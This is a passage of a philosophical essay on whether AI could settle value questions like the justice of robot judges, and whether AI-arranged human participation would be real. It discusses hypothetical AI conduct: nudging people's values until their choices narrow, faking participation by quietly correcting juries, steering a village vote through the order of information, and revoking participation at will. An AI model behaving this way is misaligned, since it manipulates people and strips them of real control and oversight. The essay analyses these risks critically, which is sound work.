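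Shulman said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI could extend expert advice to fields that people now treat as matters of "subjective judgement", including philosophy. He thinks progress on such questions is possible because some people already do better on them than others. But his examples are forecasts and vaccine policy, where later events can show who was right.

Suppose developers use the plan to find out whether justice needs people to take part. They build three AIs, with these invented results:

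| | Rule for forming beliefs | Score on checkable questions | Does justice need people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Prefer the simplest theory | 97% | No |
| Ben | Trust firm judgements about particular cases | 96% | Yes |
| Cleo | Distrust any judgement that habit or evolution can explain | 97% | No |

Ada reasons that justice means giving people what they deserve, and that requiring a human to deliver it makes the theory more complicated without explaining anything more. Ben starts from the judgement that a machine wrongs a man by sentencing him to life in prison, even if the sentence is correct, and finds no good enough reason to give up that judgement. Cleo points out that people who have known only human judges would feel this way whether or not the machine wronged the man, and so discards the feeling.

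The plan could go wrong at every step. The developers may leave out the best constitution when they choose which ones to use. The test may not separate the AIs, since very capable systems could all score close to 100 per cent and still disagree about prisons. Ada's answer follows almost directly from her taste for simplicity, so the developers have taken a principle that they found works in physics and applied it to criminal law. If they go by majority vote instead, the answer is no, but a team that had built two AIs like Ben and one like Ada would have got a yes. Once people have accepted an answer, no later event will show that it was wrong.

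They may also have reason to distrust the source. Shulman's own example is a government asking ChatGPT how to regulate the company that made it. A company that sells AI judges would have a similar interest in Ada's answer.

### The ladder plan

The other plan assumes that people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write. Many students can see that the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit argued well, though few could argue as well themselves. Human philosophers would grade AIs, and developers would train the AIs to earn higher grades. Once the AIs were better than the philosophers, they would grade the next generation of AIs, which would grade the one after that. Graders would judge the quality of the reasoning rather than the conclusion. Developers could build several of these chains of graders and trust the answers on which they agreed.

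Under this plan, philosophers might ask AIs for essays on whether justice needs participation. A good essayist would distinguish the defendant's part in a trial from the judge's, answer Susienka's argument that a machine can't recognise anyone as an equal, and admit what it couldn't explain. The AI that wrote the best essay would then grade its successors' essays. After twenty rounds, the essays might be far better than anything a human could write, and people would look up their conclusion.

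Bias may start with the human graders, who will find it hard to set aside their dislike of a conclusion. Suppose each generation of AIs picks up this bias from the last, so that the odds of the graders' favourite answer rise by only 10 per cent in each round. If the odds are even at the start, after twenty rounds they are 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7 to 1, a probability of 87 per cent. Training several separate series of AIs won't help if philosophers from the same few universities grade the first generation of each, because the series will then agree as a result of their shared bias.

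Higher up, the graders may no longer be able to tell which essay is better. A regular concertgoer can distinguish a student violinist from a professional, but perhaps not rank the two best soloists in the world. Bentham's Bulldog would find it a bit surprising if the ability to recognise good philosophy suddenly failed. But he also accepts that an ideal utilitarian, who wants to maximise well-being, and an ideal follower of Immanuel Kant, who puts duty and respect for persons first, might be equally good philosophers. The utilitarian would presumably accept a robot judge that made people better off, while the Kantian might side with Susienka. In that case the ladders would never converge, and people would still lack an agreed answer even though the essays had improved.

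### Whether skill at physics carries over to ethics

Both plans need good reasoning about one kind of question to carry over to another, and Shulman's depends on it entirely. Bentham's Bulldog admits that it may not, because success in the sciences may come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, suggests that at least part of the philosophy in ethics may be specific to humans. Teaching it to an AI would then be less like teaching physics, where one might expect all rational beings to reach the same conclusions.

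A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose an AI answers 95 per cent of checkable questions correctly. If its skill carries over, it has the same chance of being right about justice, and if not, it might as well toss a coin. Where *t* is the probability that the skill carries over, the chance of a correct answer is

0.95*t* + 0.5(1 − *t*).

With *t* at 0.6, this is 77 per cent. Raising the AI's score on checkable questions from 95 to 99 per cent increases the figure only to 79 per cent, whereas raising *t* to 0.8 increases it to 86 per cent. Once an AI is good at science, making it better at science adds little to the figure, so people would need evidence that its skill carries over to value questions.

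Developers might get some evidence about whether to trust AIs with value questions by testing them on moral questions that people now consider settled, such as whether slavery is wrong. The AIs would need to be trained only on texts from before 1700, so that they had to reach the answer largely by reasoning, because an AI that had read modern books would already know what answer was expected. If the AIs that did best at science also tended to condemn slavery, that would be a reason to listen to them about courts, though it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks our settled views might be wrong.

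Bentham's Bulldog also replies that AIs could be free of some human biases. People neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture it, so one moving story about a lonely defendant may sway them more than a thousand wrongful convictions. An AI could take all thousand into account, which would be an advantage, but that doesn't settle whether the wish for a human judge is itself a bias. Before treating it as one, as Cleo did, an AI would need to know that human judges add nothing to justice.

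### Values without a common scale

Another objection is that there may be no single best answer for an AI to find. Tasioulas doubts that values share a common scale, and in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) Raz offered a test for whether two options are equal in value or can't be ranked at all. Someone who compares the earlier human court, which decides 88 of 100 cases correctly, with the AI court, which decides 95 correctly, may conclude after careful thought that neither is better. If the two were exactly equal in value, raising the AI court's accuracy to 96 would make it better. If she still thinks neither is better, they weren't equal. Raz calls such options incommensurable.

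*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) explains why this is a difficulty for AI in particular. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that true things form a "relatively simple web", which could help a language model fill gaps and correct errors in what it has read. This works well in geography. If Prague is east of Paris, a model can infer that Paris is west of Prague and discount any text that contradicts this.

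Queloz doubts that truths about value fit together like this. If two beliefs about the position of Paris conflict, at least one of them is false. But someone may have good reason to tell a friend the truth, because it is honest, and good reason to keep quiet, because it is kind. Whichever she does, she may rightly regret not doing the other. An AI that treated every such conflict as a mistake would discard something true. Ada seems the most likely to do this, because she prefers simple theories.

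The claim about justice compares the most justice an AI could achieve alone with the most that anyone could achieve, which makes sense only if justice can be measured by a single number. Even if it can't, one can still ask whether human judges provide any part of justice that an AI court can't. If recognition by a fellow citizen is part of justice, human judges do provide something extra, and the claim is false even if recognition matters very little. An AI could answer this question without weighing recognition against accuracy. It would need to weigh them only if somebody had to choose between the two courts, and it could then report that neither court is better.

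Somebody still has to choose. Queloz argues that such a choice depends on what matters most to the person making it, and that nobody else can judge this for her. An AI can list the arguments for a career in philosophy and for one in consulting, but she has to decide, and may learn something about herself by doing so. Queloz says that even if she decides always to follow the AI's advice, she will still face questions such as whether to act now or later. This reply is weak because she could ask the AI about those too. His argument also fits careers better than courts, because a country's courts belong to all its citizens, who would have to work out together what matters most to them.

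### Targets that form along the way

*The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) argues that some targets, meaning whatever determines what counts as success, become definite only as people pursue them. In the paper's terms, interaction *reveals* a target when it brings out a standard that a person already had but couldn't express. It *refines* a target when it makes a vague standard more specific without changing its direction, and *constitutes* one when it forms the standard or replaces it with another. For example, a woman might ask an AI for a picture of a modern coffee shop, look at several, realise that she wants a warm neighbourhood café, and start judging the pictures by that standard instead.

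Fourati and colleagues give three grounds for people to keep working with AI:

| Ground | Depends on what AI can't do? | Depends on people valuing participation? | Remains as AI improves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical or complementarity: people contribute something that AI lacks | Yes | No | Only if useful differences remain |
| Normative or developmental: people are accountable, learn, or value taking part | No | Yes | Yes, if people go on valuing it |
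| Emergence: the target forms through interaction | No | No | Yes |

The middle row would not satisfy Susienka, because if a defendant is owed recognition, he is still owed it after everyone has stopped caring about it.

An obvious objection to the emergence ground is that a good enough AI could predict the café and draw it straight away. Fourati and colleagues answer that the woman might reject the picture, because she hasn't made the comparisons that would have led her to prefer it. They add that if the AI also explains the café so well that she accepts it, the interaction has still taken place, "compressed into a single persuasive exchange". They concede a lot here, because listening to one persuasive explanation of what justice requires involves far less participation than arguing about it with one's neighbours for a year.

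They also offer a small model to show that exact prediction can be impossible. A person's target is either 0 or 1, and in each round it switches with probability ε for reasons nobody can foresee. The chance of predicting every step over *T* rounds is then at most (1 − ε)ᵀ. With ε at 5 per cent and 100 rounds, that is about 0.6 per cent. However, an AI that wants to skip the process needs to know only where it ends. The chance that the last target matches the first is

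(1 + (1 − 2ε)ᵀ) / 2,

which is 67 per cent after 10 rounds and almost exactly 50 per cent after 100. So the AI can't predict the end either, but only because the people in this model never settle on anything. If real discussions tend towards a stable conclusion, an AI might predict the conclusion without knowing how people would reach it.

The theory also covers only what Fourati and colleagues call human-driven targets, which rest on people's own evaluations. The picture of the café is clearly one. Justice may be one in part. Whether a landlord has behaved reasonably seems to depend on what people who live together come to expect of one another, so they have to take part in settling it. But punishing an innocent man would be unjust even if a whole country had come to approve of it, and an AI could know that without waiting for people to discuss it.

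### An AI that arranges participation

A defender of AI can accept that people's own activity is part of justice, education and self-government, and reply that an AI which knew this would arrange for people to take part. It would summon juries, hold back the answers in mathematics lessons, and let the villagers choose some of the roads. The defender is now claiming that an AI could decide everything, including how much people do, rather than that it could achieve everything of value while people did nothing. This is the most serious reply to the case for participation, because the defender can accept all of the case's claims about value and still put the AI in charge.

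Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, worked out an early version of such an AI. They worry about systems that do what people intend but also change what people intend, because people with simpler goals are easier to satisfy. In one simulation, a person chooses 10,000 times among four options that are equally good in the long run. Random influences shift how much she values each one, and she keeps using all four. The researchers then add an AI that recommends the option it expects her to value most and slightly raises its value to her. Each nudge is 1/200 the size of the random influences, but one option eventually crowds out the rest. A fixed limit on how far the AI can shift her values prevents this. Because the researchers built the nudge into the simulation, the result shows how little influence is enough, but not whether real systems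 would exert it.

Their remedy is to give the AI a separate objective of preserving agency, by which they mean people's future ability to choose and reach goals that are good for them. If *g*₁ to *g*ₖ are the goals open to a person at time *t*, and *f* measures how valuable and how achievable each one is, her agency is

*F*ₜ = *f*(*g*₁,ₜ) + … + *f*(*g*ₖ,ₜ).

A simple sum would let a large gain in one goal hide the loss of another. Mitelut and colleagues therefore score an action *a* by

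*K′*(*F*ₜ, *a*) = *U*₁ *f*(*g*₁,ₜ₊₁) + … + *U*ₖ *f*(*g*ₖ,ₜ₊₁).

Here *U* is 1 for any goal worth at least as much after the action as before it, and a penalty factor, ζ, for any goal worth less. Adding up these scores for everyone affected gives *K*ʷ. The AI then picks the action with the highest value of

*E*(*a*) + *K*ʷ(*F*ₜ, *a*),

where *E*(*a*) is how highly it expects people to rate the action, given what they intend. Mitelut and colleagues say that the penalty makes it possible for no economic gain to outweigh a loss of agency.

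The formula can stop an AI from taking over most of people's decisions but still let it take over all of them. Leaving *E* aside, suppose villagers have three goals worth 10 points each: staying healthy, earning a living and choosing their own roads. If an AI took over nearly all the decisions about roads, the first two goals would rise to 16 points each and the third would fall to 2. The simple sum would rise from 30 to 34, so the AI would take over. With ζ set at −2, the score would be 16 + 16 − 4 = 28, below the original 30, so the AI would leave the villagers alone. But ζ multiplies whatever is left of a goal, so it has no effect once the AI takes over every decision and the third goal falls to 0. The score would then be 16 + 16 + 0 = 32, and the AI would go ahead.

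Subtracting a penalty proportional to the loss easily fixes this. With a penalty of two points for every point lost, the partial takeover scores 34 − 16 = 18 and the complete one 32 − 20 = 12, so the AI rejects both. But *F* would still measure only what people could do, not what they do. A village where everyone may vote on the roads and nobody does would get the full score. For the AI to ensure that people take part, its objective would need another term, and somebody would have to decide how many points an hour of jury service was worth.

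### Whether arranged participation is make-believe

A father who lets his three-year-old "help" with a cake, then remixes it when she isn't looking, lets her take part without relying on her work. An AI could do the same to adults. Mitelut and colleagues distinguish being in control from feeling in control, and cite psychological experiments in which people felt control they didn't have. An AI that aimed to make people feel in control could give nursing-home residents plants to look after and have a robot water the plants at night.

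Participation can be real even when somebody else arranged it. A government programme and an economist arranged the votes in the Indonesian villages Olken studied, but the villagers chose their projects. Participation is real if people could have changed the result by acting differently. A jury fails this test if an AI quietly corrects its verdicts.

Real participation therefore requires the AI to let people make mistakes. If people decide 88% of cases correctly and the AI would decide 95% correctly, leaving 1,000 cases to people means 70 more wrong judgments. If the AI stepped in whenever it was sure that a jury was mistaken, the jurors would decide very little. The AI would do better to give people the decisions that have no correct answer until somebody makes them, such as what a landlord may reasonably ask of a tenant.

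People also need to know what depends on them. People who do crosswords know that the setter has the answers, and they don't mind. But a mathematician who had spent ten years on a problem would mind if she learned that an AI had hidden the proof so that she could have the satisfaction of finding it. She would have been doing pointless work without knowing it. If the AI had told her at the start, she could have decided whether she wanted to do mathematics on those terms.

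An AI that arranges a discussion can also decide its outcome. Suppose it foresees that villagers will vote for a bridge if they hear about floods first, and for a school if they hear about class sizes first. Its choice of order then determines the result. Fourati and colleagues accept that AI will always influence targets that form through interaction. They count this influence as manipulation when it undermines people's ability to recognise, contest or redirect it. By this standard, the AI should tell the villagers what it foresees, or let them draw lots for the order.

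### Whether the AI could take it back

An AI that arranges for people to take part could also stop doing so. People would have juries and village votes only with its permission, much as a slave with a kind master has freedom only while the master allows it. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to keep revising their values in response to good arguments, because he fears they might otherwise lock in a moral mistake. But an AI that summons juries this year because it believes justice requires them might find a better argument next year and abolish them. An AI that could never change its mind would keep the juries, but also any mistake it had made about them.

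Mitelut and colleagues ask whether it would ever be completely safe to hand over nearly all human agency, even to an AI that protected that agency at the time. In a Forethought podcast, Bentham's Bulldog discusses whether people should be able to take back control after a handoff. If they should, an AI can help them stay able to do so, for instance by leaving them enough decisions to keep in practice. But the AI can't also make the final decision about whether they keep that power, because the power would then depend on its permission too.

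People would have to decide for themselves at least whether to hand value questions to AI. This need not take much of their time. A country could let an AI organise its courts, schools and local votes for decades, and hold a referendum every ten years on whether to continue. The AI would have to stay out of the campaign, because if it could predict how people would vote after each possible debate, it could determine the result by choosing which debate they had.
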